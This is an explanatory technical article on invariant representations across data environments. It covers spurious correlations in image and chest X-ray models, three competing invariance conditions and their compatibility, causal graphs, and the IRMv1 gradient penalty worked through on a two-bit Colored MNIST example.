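# Invariant representations across environments and how to measure their violation

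## Environments, representations and unstable correlations

In machine learning, an invariant representation is a summary of the input whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries, years or groups of people. A model can fit all of them well by using features that lead to wrong predictions on data from a new source. Researchers who study invariance try to detect this problem beforehand, using only the differences between the training sources. They have proposed many measures of how far a representation falls short of invariance, all of which build on the same few definitions.

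### Basic definitions

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Many papers call this a "domain". *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two words as synonyms and uses $E$ for the variable that records each example's environment.

A model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ usually has two parts. A function $\Phi$ maps the raw input to a *representation* $Z=\Phi(X)$, and a *final classifier* $w$ maps $Z$ to a prediction. Their composition $f=w\circ\Phi$ is the *predictor*. In a neural network, $Z$ is typically the output of the second-to-last layer, but the choice of where to divide the model is partly a matter of convenience. If the predictor outputs a single number, such as a probability, that number can also count as a representation.

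The *risk* of a predictor in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ grows with the error of the prediction. A common choice is the square loss, $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier, pools all the examples regardless of environment and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss. This works well when new examples come from the same distribution as the pool.

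Correlations often don't hold across environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets the harder goal of using a few training environments to find a predictor whose worst risk is low over a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of related environments, most of them unobserved.

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f)$$

"OOD" stands for "out of distribution". The set of environments must be limited because no predictor could work in an environment where the labels were unrelated to anything. Arjovsky and colleagues allow hypothetical environments, even ones where the Sun is switched off, but require the label to have the same average value given its direct causes in every environment.

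### Cows on beaches and X-rays from other hospitals

A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. The name is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real in the training data but does not hold elsewhere.

The standard example of an unstable correlation is the one between cows and grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed the labels that a commercial image recogniser gave to pictures of cows in different places. Its top label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows on beaches. Most photographs of cows include grass, so treating grass as evidence of a cow adds almost no error in training.

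The same paper also reports a controlled experiment, which is stronger evidence than a few photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the old locations and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal more than halved both error rates, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at old ones. So the scenery probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

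Larger and newer models still have this problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to quite unrelated, and tested 35 vision models on the resulting images. Every model's accuracy fell as the background became less related, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related backgrounds. When the object was missing, six representative models still named its class 13% of the time on average. The drops in accuracy are also averages, and on a minority of backgrounds, mostly human-related scenes, accuracy rose with the mismatch.

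In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cues that can mislead models that answer questions about images, such as an open umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. The 15 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored roughly 30 to 50 points lower on synthetic images containing such cues than on ordinary questions. They built the set from one model's mistakes and kept only cues that lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points, so the results show that the weakness exists but give little evidence of how often it matters.

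The medical case shows more clearly where the unstable correlation comes from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network could identify the source hospital from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and the NIH. A model could therefore detect pneumonia tolerably well by recognizing the hospital, without using any signs of disease. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing). Ranking patients purely by hospital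 gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data.

A network trained on that pool scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana, though the Indiana figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 positive cases. Within each training hospital, the network scored lower still, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Images from one hospital look much alike in the features that identify the hospital, so those features can't help separate its patients, and much of the pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart. To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 patients per hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the pool. With a roughly tenfold difference in rates, its score improved on the pool but not at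 Indiana.

Information about the environment runs through the whole X-ray image, so hiding the telltale marks does not remove it. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) cropped images from four public X-ray collections to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where technicians' markers usually sit. A network still identified the source collection with about 99% accuracy, and it did nearly as well on images showing only heart and lung tissue.

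Some spurious features are local objects, such as chest drains. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that detects drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. In the newer medical model that the paper studies, the gap was small (0.840 against 0.812) and some of the drain labels were wrong, so the evidence for a shortcut in that model is weaker.

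Testing a model at a new hospital catches many failures. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found COVID-19 detectors that looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. They also warn that a good result on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on the disease. The new hospital's data may contain the same shortcut.

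### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of using differences between environments as evidence came from causal statistics. The distribution of a variable $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that leaves $Y$'s own mechanism unchanged. Economists called this property "autonomy" as early as the 1940s. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a search procedure called invariant causal prediction.

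For each subset of the input variables, the procedure fits a linear regression of $Y$ on those inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the error distribution are the same in all environments. It outputs the inputs common to all the subsets that pass. If the test has significance level $\alpha$, the true set of direct causes passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the intersection contains only direct causes, so false discoveries are rare whatever the environments look like. But the method is conservative, and given a single environment it identifies no causes.

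Searching over subsets of inputs does not work on images, for two reasons. The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so twenty inputs already give more than a million. More fundamentally, pixels are the wrong inputs. A pixel that falls on a cow's flank in one photograph falls on grass in the next, so no choice of pixels will have a stable relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the real-world things that the camera captured, and that a method must first recover something like those things from the pixels. They proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation instead of selecting inputs and requires that a single final classifier using it be optimal in every training environment.

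### Colored MNIST and its two-bit version

To test this, Arjovsky and colleagues built an artificial problem, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST collection of grayscale handwritten digits. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the final label, so predicting it from digit shape alone can be at most 75% accurate. Each image also gets a colour bit, which copies the final label and is then flipped with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Images with colour bit 1 are red, and the others are green. Digit shape corresponds to the cow, and colour to the grass.

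*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces the images with two bits, so almost everything about the example can be worked out by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and disagrees with $Y$ with probability 0.25 in every environment. The bit $X_2$ stands for the colour and disagrees with $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the first training environment, 0.2 in the second and 0.9 at test.

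Take predictors of the form $aX_2$, with square loss. The risk is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(aX_2-Y)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(a^2+1-2a\,\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]\big)$$

which is lowest at $a=\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]=1-2\beta$. The best multiplier is thus 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.6 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from both gives 0.7, a compromise that is optimal in neither. At test the best multiplier would be $-0.8$. The same calculation for $X_1$ gives 0.5 everywhere.

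The table compares $0.5X_1$, $0.7X_2$ and the predictor ERM finds when given both bits. Accuracy is how often the sign of the prediction matches $Y$, and the square-loss risk is in brackets.

| Predictor | Training, $\beta=0.1$ | Training, $\beta=0.2$ | Test, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5X_1$ | 75% (0.375) | 75% (0.375) | 75% (0.375) |
| $0.7X_2$ | 90% (0.185) | 80% (0.325) | 10% (1.305) |
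| ERM on both bits | 90% (0.167) | 80% (0.269) | 10% (0.985) |

$X_2$ is the better feature on the training data. ERM also uses $X_1$, but only to adjust its confidence. When the two bits disagree, the sign of its prediction follows $X_2$. At test time it is wrong nine times out of ten, and its risk is nearly double the 0.5 from always predicting zero. Minimising the worst training risk would not help much. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with the environments reweighted, and under any weighting of these two, $X_2$ has an error rate between 0.1 and 0.2, still lower than that of $X_1$.

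Now let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contain every value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The risk of $0.5X_1$ is 0.375 in every environment, and no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. At $\beta=0.5$ the colour is unrelated to the label, so only $X_1$ is useful for prediction, and the lowest risk achievable with $X_1$ is 0.375. The risk of $0.7X_2$ rises towards 1.445 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

This verdict assumes that future environments could have any $\beta$ in the whole range. When $\beta$ is below 0.25, colour gives more accurate predictions than shape, so someone who expected all future environments to resemble the first two would be right to use colour. The only hint in the training data that future environments might differ is the change in $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2. Pooling and shuffling the examples replaces these two values with a single 0.15 and removes the hint.

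Two inputs give only four subsets, few enough to apply the method of Peters and colleagues by hand. Given enough data, $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ fail the test of equality across the training environments, while $\{X_1\}$ passes. The empty set also passes, because the labels are evenly split in both environments, so the intersection of the passing subsets is empty. A causal analyst may accept the empty set as the safe answer, but a classifier has to output something. Kamath and colleagues find the same ambiguity among predictors. Over the whole range of $\beta$, exactly two are invariant, the one that always outputs zero and the one that uses $X_1$ alone. Invariance alone does not determine which to use, so IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk, which is 0.5 for the zero predictor and 0.375 for the one that uses $X_1$.

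## Three conditions that are all called invariance

Both invariant predictors in the two-bit example meet the same condition, which is that the average label for a given output is the same in every environment. Researchers also call two other conditions "invariance". In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) sorted training methods by the condition they are meant to enforce and pointed out that these conditions often contradict one another. A model can therefore do perfectly on one measure of violation and badly on another even when both measurements are correct.

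### What each condition requires

*Marginal invariance* means that the representation has the same distribution in every environment. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and any value $z$,

$$P(Z=z\mid E=e)=P(Z=z\mid E=e')$$

or $Z\perp E$ for short, where $\perp$ stands for "is independent of". Seeing $Z$ then gives no clue to the environment.

*Class-conditional invariance* compares only examples that have the same label:

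$$P(Z=z\mid Y=y,E=e)=P(Z=z\mid Y=y,E=e')$$

or $Z\perp E\mid Y$. Here $Z$ may give clues to the environment, but no more than the label already gives.

*Predictive invariance* compares examples that have the same representation, and requires their labels to have the same distribution:

$$P(Y=y\mid Z=z,E=e)=P(Y=y\mid Z=z,E=e')$$

or $Y\perp E\mid Z$. This is the usual meaning of "invariant" in work that builds on IRM. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, define a spurious correlation as a failure of this condition.

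A test can satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other two. Suppose a pneumonia test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of patients without pneumonia, at both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its result is then class-conditionally invariant. But the base rate, the share of positive labels, was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. The test would therefore come out positive for 34% of patients at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH, which violates marginal invariance. It would violate predictive invariance by more, because a positive result would mean an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at the NIH.

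Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list well-known training methods under each condition. Methods that match feature distributions across environments aim at marginal invariance, methods that match them within each class aim at class-conditional invariance, and IRM aims at predictive invariance. If demographic groups replace environments and a model's score replaces $Z$, the three conditions become the fairness criteria called independence, separation and sufficiency.

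### One classifier that is optimal everywhere

The definition that Arjovsky and colleagues gave for IRM doesn't mention independence at all. A representation $\Phi$ is invariant in their sense if some single classifier $w$ has the lowest possible risk in every environment at once:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every }e$$

For the square loss and the logistic loss, this amounts to a condition on averages. Kamath and colleagues write out the following proof. If $\bar w$ can be any function, we can choose its value at each $z$ freely, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each $z$. Let $\omega$ be the value chosen at $z$, and let $m_e(z)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z,E=e]$ be the average label at $z$ in environment $e$.

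With square loss, the expected loss at $z$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(\omega-m_e(z)\big)^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z=z,E=e)$$

and the best choice is $\omega=m_e(z)$.

With logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\omega Y})$, and labels $\pm1$, let $p$ be the probability that $Y=1$ given $z$ and $e$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives $1/(1+e^{-\omega})=p$. Since $m_e(z)=2p-1$, the best choice is

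$$\omega=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{1+m_e(z)}{1-m_e(z)}$$

which rises strictly with $m_e(z)$. Under either loss, then, two environments share a best value at $z$ exactly when they share the average label there. If one $w$ is optimal everywhere, the averages must agree at every $z$ that occurs in more than one environment. Conversely, if they agree, taking the best value at each $z$ from any environment where that $z$ occurs gives a $w$ that is optimal everywhere.

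The argument has a small gap in the logistic case. If $Z$ determines the label, the best $\omega$ is infinite and no exact minimiser exists. Kamath and colleagues fix this by requiring only that the risk of $w$ be within any chosen distance of the lowest risk. The argument has a larger gap if $w$ must be linear, because the step that treats each $z$ separately then fails.

IRM's definition and predictive invariance coincide for a two-valued label, because the average determines the whole distribution, but IRM's definition is weaker for a numerical label. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, with variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, so IRM's definition holds even though the noise variance differs. Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ here because it compares whole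 error distributions.

The restriction to values of $z$ that occur in more than one environment matters because it can leave nothing to compare. The *support* of $Z$ in an environment is the set of values it can take there, and if the supports don't overlap, any representation meets the definition. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH come close to this case, because the source can nearly always be identified from the image. A representation that keeps the whole image hardly ever takes the same value at both hospitals, so a flexible $w$ can apply one rule to Mount Sinai images and another to NIH images and be optimal at both. A representation that reveals the hospital also satisfies the independence formula, because the hospital's name then adds no information. Meeting either condition in this way doesn't help at a third hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that without further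 assumptions there is no reason to expect good predictions outside the values seen in training, so they assume that $w$ has a simple form, such as a linear one.

A representation can also meet the conditions by carrying no information. If $Z$ is constant, marginal and class-conditional invariance always hold. Predictive invariance holds if the base rates are equal, because the label's distribution given a constant is its overall distribution. This is why the zero predictor counts as invariant in the two-bit example. A constant would fail predictive invariance at Mount Sinai and the NIH, where the base rates differ. A low violation therefore means little unless the predictor is also checked for accuracy.

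### The two-bit example under each condition

The table gives the relevant probabilities for four representations, with $\beta=0.1$ before the slash and $\beta=0.2$ after it. For the pair of bits, "$Z=1$" means that both bits are 1.

| Representation | $P(Z=1)$ | $P(Z=1\mid Y=1)$ | $P(Y=1\mid Z=1)$ | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (shape) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | all three |
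| $X_2$ (colour) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | marginal |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.5 / 0.5 | predictive |
| $(X_1,X_2)$ | 0.35 / 0.325 | 0.675 / 0.60 | 0.964 / 0.923 | none |

Colour is marginally invariant, even though it is the feature a method should reject. Half the images are red in both environments, so comparing colour across the environments shows a difference only if the comparison includes the label.

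A condition that separates two features in theory can fail to separate them in training, as Kaur and colleagues found on a version of Colored MNIST. Matching the average representation across environments gave 29.7% accuracy in an unseen environment, against 30.9% for ERM. Matching the averages within each class did no better, at 29.4%, even though colour violates class-conditional invariance.

Kamath and colleagues checked every way of grouping the four possible inputs and found that the product $X_1X_2$ satisfies predictive invariance, even though it depends on colour and how often shape and colour agree changes between environments. It satisfies the condition because whether shape and colour agree gives no information about the label, so the best predictor that uses the product is again the zero predictor.

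### Which conditions can hold together

The joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ in an environment can be written in two ways:

$$P(z\mid e)\,P(y\mid z,e)=P(y\mid e)\,P(z\mid y,e)$$

The joint distribution of a representation Z and a label Y in environment e can be factored in two ways, so p_e(z) p_e(y | z) = p_e(y) p_e(z | y). Across environments, p_e(z) stays the same under marginal invariance, p_e(y | z) under predictive invariance, p_e(y) under equal base rates, and p_e(z | y) under class-conditional invariance. All the compatibility results follow from this identity.

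Suppose marginal and predictive invariance both hold. Then the left side doesn't depend on $e$. Summing it over $z$ gives $P(y\mid e)$, so the base rates are equal. Dividing it by the base rate shows that class-conditional invariance holds too. Starting from the right side, the same argument shows that class-conditional invariance implies the other two conditions when base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, neither marginal nor predictive invariance alone implies class-conditional invariance, as colour and the product $X_1X_2$ show.

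Now suppose class-conditional and predictive invariance both hold. Take a value $z$ that occurs with both labels, write the equation once for each label, and divide. The factor $P(z\mid e)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=-1\mid z)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid e)}{P(Y=-1\mid e)}\cdot\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=-1)}$$

Only the ratio of base rates could depend on $e$, and the other terms determine it, so the base rates are the same in every environment. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) state the matching result for fairness criteria, assuming that every combination of score, label and group has positive probability. With two labels, this only needs to hold at one value of $z$. Some such assumption is necessary, because a representation that determines the label can satisfy both conditions whatever the base rates are.

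That leaves marginal and class-conditional invariance. Let $\pi_e$ be the base rate in environment $e$. With two labels,

$$P(z)=\pi_e\,P(z\mid Y=1)+(1-\pi_e)\,P(z\mid Y=-1)$$

Subtracting this equation for $e'$ from the one for $e$ gives

$$(\pi_e-\pi_{e'})\big[P(z\mid Y=1)-P(z\mid Y=-1)\big]=0$$

Either the base rates are equal, or $Z$ has the same distribution under both labels and cannot help to predict them.

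If a binary label has different base rates across environments, a representation that is informative but imperfect can satisfy at most one of the three conditions. This applies to the pneumonia data, and better training would not change it.

Requiring marginal invariance in such a case reduces accuracy. Suppose a model predicts "positive" equally often in two environments. In each one, that rate can differ from the base rate by at most the model's error rate, so the two error rates must add up to at least $|\pi_e-\pi_{e'}|$, a bound that Parikh and colleagues cite from earlier work. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, the sum is at least 33 percentage points. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection with base rates of 1/2 and 9/10, but they say accuracy in the second environment is at most 20%, which looks like a slip. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment predicts "positive"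 half the time. If it does the same in the second, it can correctly label up to 50% of the examples as positive and 10% as negative, for a maximum accuracy of 60%.

### Causal graphs behind the conditions

Which condition makes sense depends on how the data were generated. A causal graph shows this with arrows from causes to effects, so an arrow from $E$ points to a variable that the environment influences directly. A path of arrows carries association unless one conditions on a variable in the middle, but a path where two arrows meet head to head, as in $Y\to S\leftarrow E$, carries association only if one conditions on $S$ or on something $S$ influences.

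Below, $V$ is a feature worth keeping and $S$ is a spurious one. The pairing of graphs and conditions follows a theorem of Wang and Veitch, but the graphs here omit the theorem's hidden common causes for simplicity.

| How the label arises | Graph | Condition that $V$ satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Features cause the label | $E\to V\to Y\to S\leftarrow E$ | predictive |
| The label causes the features | $E\to Y\to V$ and $Y\to S\leftarrow E$ | class-conditional |
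| The environment acts on the label directly | $V\to Y\leftarrow E\to S$ | marginal |

Changing the base rate in the two-bit example shows how the first two rows differ. Suppose shape causes the label, so $X_1$ is drawn first and the label agrees with it 75% of the time. If a new environment has $X_1=1$ in 90% of examples instead of 50%, $P(Y=1\mid X_1=1)$ stays at 0.75, but $P(X_1=1\mid Y=1)$ rises from 0.75 to 0.96. Now suppose the label is drawn first and shape agrees with it 75% of the time. If 90% of labels are positive in the new environment, $P(X_1=1\mid Y=1)$ stays at 0.75 and $P(Y=1\mid X_1=1)$ rises to 0.96. In the original example, shape and label are each split evenly, so both causal orders produce identical data and $X_1$ satisfies all three conditions.

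Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the features in image recognition or the features cause the label. Wang and Veitch say the label causes the features in Colored MNIST, and they report that IRM fails on a simplified version when base rates differ. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one speaker argues that in most supervised learning the features cause the label, because people look at the picture and then write down the label.

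When the label causes the features, usually no classifier is optimal in every environment, because the best prediction shifts with the base rate. To fix this, Wang and Veitch weight each example by $P_0(Y)/P_e(Y)$, where $P_0$ is any fixed label distribution. This equalises the base rates, and class-conditional invariance then implies predictive invariance. They add that IRM users often rebalance their data this way without reporting it, which changes the assumed causal structure.

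Predictive invariance needs care when the features include both causes and effects of the label. Wald and colleagues give the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking (a cause), infections visible on an X-ray (a stable effect) and technicians' marks (an unstable effect). They class the infections as satisfying predictive invariance, which is right only if cancer is equally common everywhere. But smoking habits vary between hospitals in their example, so cancer rates presumably vary too, and the same infection then implies a different risk at different hospitals. Smoking and infections together do satisfy the condition, because smoking accounts for the difference in rates.

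Class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, but not when the mix of cases within a class changes. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. Forcing $Z$ to have the same distribution among the sick patients in both groups means giving the same representation to patients who are not equally ill. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that even the true causal features can violate both marginal and class-conditional invariance when the objects sampled differ between environments. In Colored MNIST, this would happen if one environment had more 3s and fewer 1s.

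*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) had earlier presented a similar pairing, with a known irrelevant factor, such as a film's genre, in place of the environment. A reviewer's opinion of a film causes the text of the review, so a model that predicts star ratings from text should be class-conditionally invariant to genre. Votes on whether a product review is "helpful" instead depend on the text. If book buyers both write more cheerful reviews and vote more readily, the right condition is marginal invariance to cheerfulness. The right condition changes again if the association comes from data selection, such as keeping only films with at least 100 reviews. Veitch and colleagues also warn that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy the right one and still respond to the irrelevant factor.

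The last row of the table is the hardest for IRM. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. Two patients with identical lungs can then get different labels, and in general no representation of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital, except one that reveals the hospital. That representation meets the condition only because its supports in different hospitals don't overlap. Marginal invariance of $V$ remains possible if the hospitals see similar patients, but it doesn't make the relation between $V$ and the label more stable. Slavutsky and Blei model the environment's effect on the label explicitly. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require only part of the label's distribution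 to stay fixed and estimate the rest from unlabelled data in the new environment.

Chest X-rays could fall under any of the three rows, depending on what the label records. If it records the disease itself, confirmed by another test, the label causes the image. If it records a radiologist's reading, the image causes the label. If radiologists at different hospitals use different criteria, the hospital also directly affects the label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for all the kinds of shift they consider. They also find that in general one cannot tell from the data alone which kind is present, so someone has to know how the labels were made.

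## Measuring violation by the gradient of a shared classifier

Once we have chosen predictive invariance based on how the labels arose, training a model to satisfy it requires a measure of how far the model falls short. The best-known measure is the penalty in IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version of IRM. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, still describes IRMv1 as the most widely adopted implementation of IRM. Roughly, the penalty measures whether scaling all of a model's outputs slightly up or down would lower its risk in any single environment.

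### From a constraint to a penalty

IRM begins as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The constraint is IRM's definition of invariance, and the sum rewards accuracy. The problem is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which the solver would have to repeat after every change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

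$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, so $D$ has to change smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$.

The obvious choice for $D$ is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier. With a linear $w$ and square loss, least squares gives the best classifier as a formula, with both averages taken in environment $e$:

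$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[ZY],\qquad D_{\text{dist}}=\lVert w-w^e_\Phi\rVert^2$$

This measure fails near the representation it is supposed to find. Arjovsky and colleagues show this on a regression problem, and the same problem occurs in the two-bit example. Let $Z=(X_1,\,cX_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much colour the representation contains, and let $w=(0.5,\,0)$, which ignores the colour. In the environment with $\beta=0.1$, the best linear predictor from both bits is $0.214X_1+0.714X_2$. The best classifier on $Z$ therefore has a second coefficient of $0.714/c$, which is large when $c$ is small. The distance is then $0.286^2+(0.714/c)^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. At $c=0$ the representation contains no colour, $w$ is optimal, and the distance drops to zero. For any other $c$, gradient descent on this measure would add colour to the representation.

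The large coefficients come from the matrix inverse. Without it, the condition for the best classifier is $\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[ZY]$, which statisticians call the normal equations. The second candidate measures how far $w$ is from satisfying them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[ZY]\,\big\rVert^2$$

In the example this comes to $0.36c^2$. The table compares the two measures as the colour fades out.

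| $c$ | Distance between classifiers | Normal-equation residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.087 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.0036 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it changes smoothly. But halving $Z$ and doubling $w$ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the predictor or its risk. Training could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the representation.

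Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance. This loses little generality, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible linear change to the classifier. The representation must then make this $w$ the best classifier in every environment. If $w$ is $(1,0,\dots,0)$, only the first component of $Z$ affects the prediction, so the others can be dropped. The representation is then a single number, the model's output $f(X)$, and the classifier multiplies it by 1. The test is whether some other multiplier would do better. For linear models, they prove that a predictor passes this test in every environment exactly when it could have passed with some larger linear representation.

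With the half square loss, the normal-equation residual is the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier:

$$g_e=\frac{d}{dw}\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(wf-Y)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1}=\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$$

Any differentiable loss has such a derivative, and for a convex loss it is zero only when 1 is the best multiplier. This gives the general form of IRMv1:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

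For the logistic loss, let $p(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ be the probability that the model assigns to $Y=1$. The derivative is then the average of $f$ times the error in that probability, which is $p(f)-1$ for a positive label and $p(f)$ for a negative one. If the model has several outputs, the same $w$ multiplies them all.

### The penalty on the two-bit example

For $f=0.7X_2$, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is 0.49 in both environments, while $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ is $0.7\times0.8=0.56$ in the first and $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ in the second. The gradients are therefore $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, so larger outputs would lower the risk in the first environment and smaller outputs would lower it in the second. The penalty is 0.0049 in each environment. For $f=0.5X_1$, both averages are 0.25 in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

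The two gradients for $0.7X_2$ add up to zero because 0.7 is the best multiplier for the pooled data. The pooled gradient is zero for any predictor that ERM has trained to its optimum, so checking it would not reveal a violation. Squaring each environment's gradient before adding keeps the gradients from cancelling.

ERM on both bits gives the predictor $0.29X_1+0.60X_2$, whose gradients are $\mp0.042$. Its penalty is only 0.0018 per environment, although it is wrong nine times out of ten at test. Its total training risk is 0.44, against 0.75 for $0.5X_1$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 87 before $0.5X_1$ has a lower objective value than the ERM solution.

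Such small values are hard to estimate from the small random batches used in training. If $\hat g$ is the gradient in one batch, the average of $\hat g^2$ over many batches is $g_e^2$ plus the variance of $\hat g$, so squaring the batch gradient overstates the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two independent batches from the same environment and multiply their gradients. The product averages to $g_e^2$. Their sample code shuffles each environment's examples and uses the odd-numbered ones for one batch and the even-numbered ones for the other.

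For $0.5X_1$, the gradient from a single example is $-0.25$ when shape and label agree and $0.75$ when they disagree, with variance 0.1875. Without the correction, squaring the gradient from a batch of 100 would give this perfectly invariant predictor an average penalty of 0.0019, about the same as the true penalty of the ERM solution. Multiplying the gradients from two batches avoids this bias, though the result is noisy and can be negative.

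### The original results on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on Colored MNIST and averaged the results over ten runs. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on grayscale images reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% limit for a classifier that uses only shape. The IRMv1 result was striking in 2019 because the method removed most of the reliance on colour even though nothing in its training objective identified colour as the feature to ignore.

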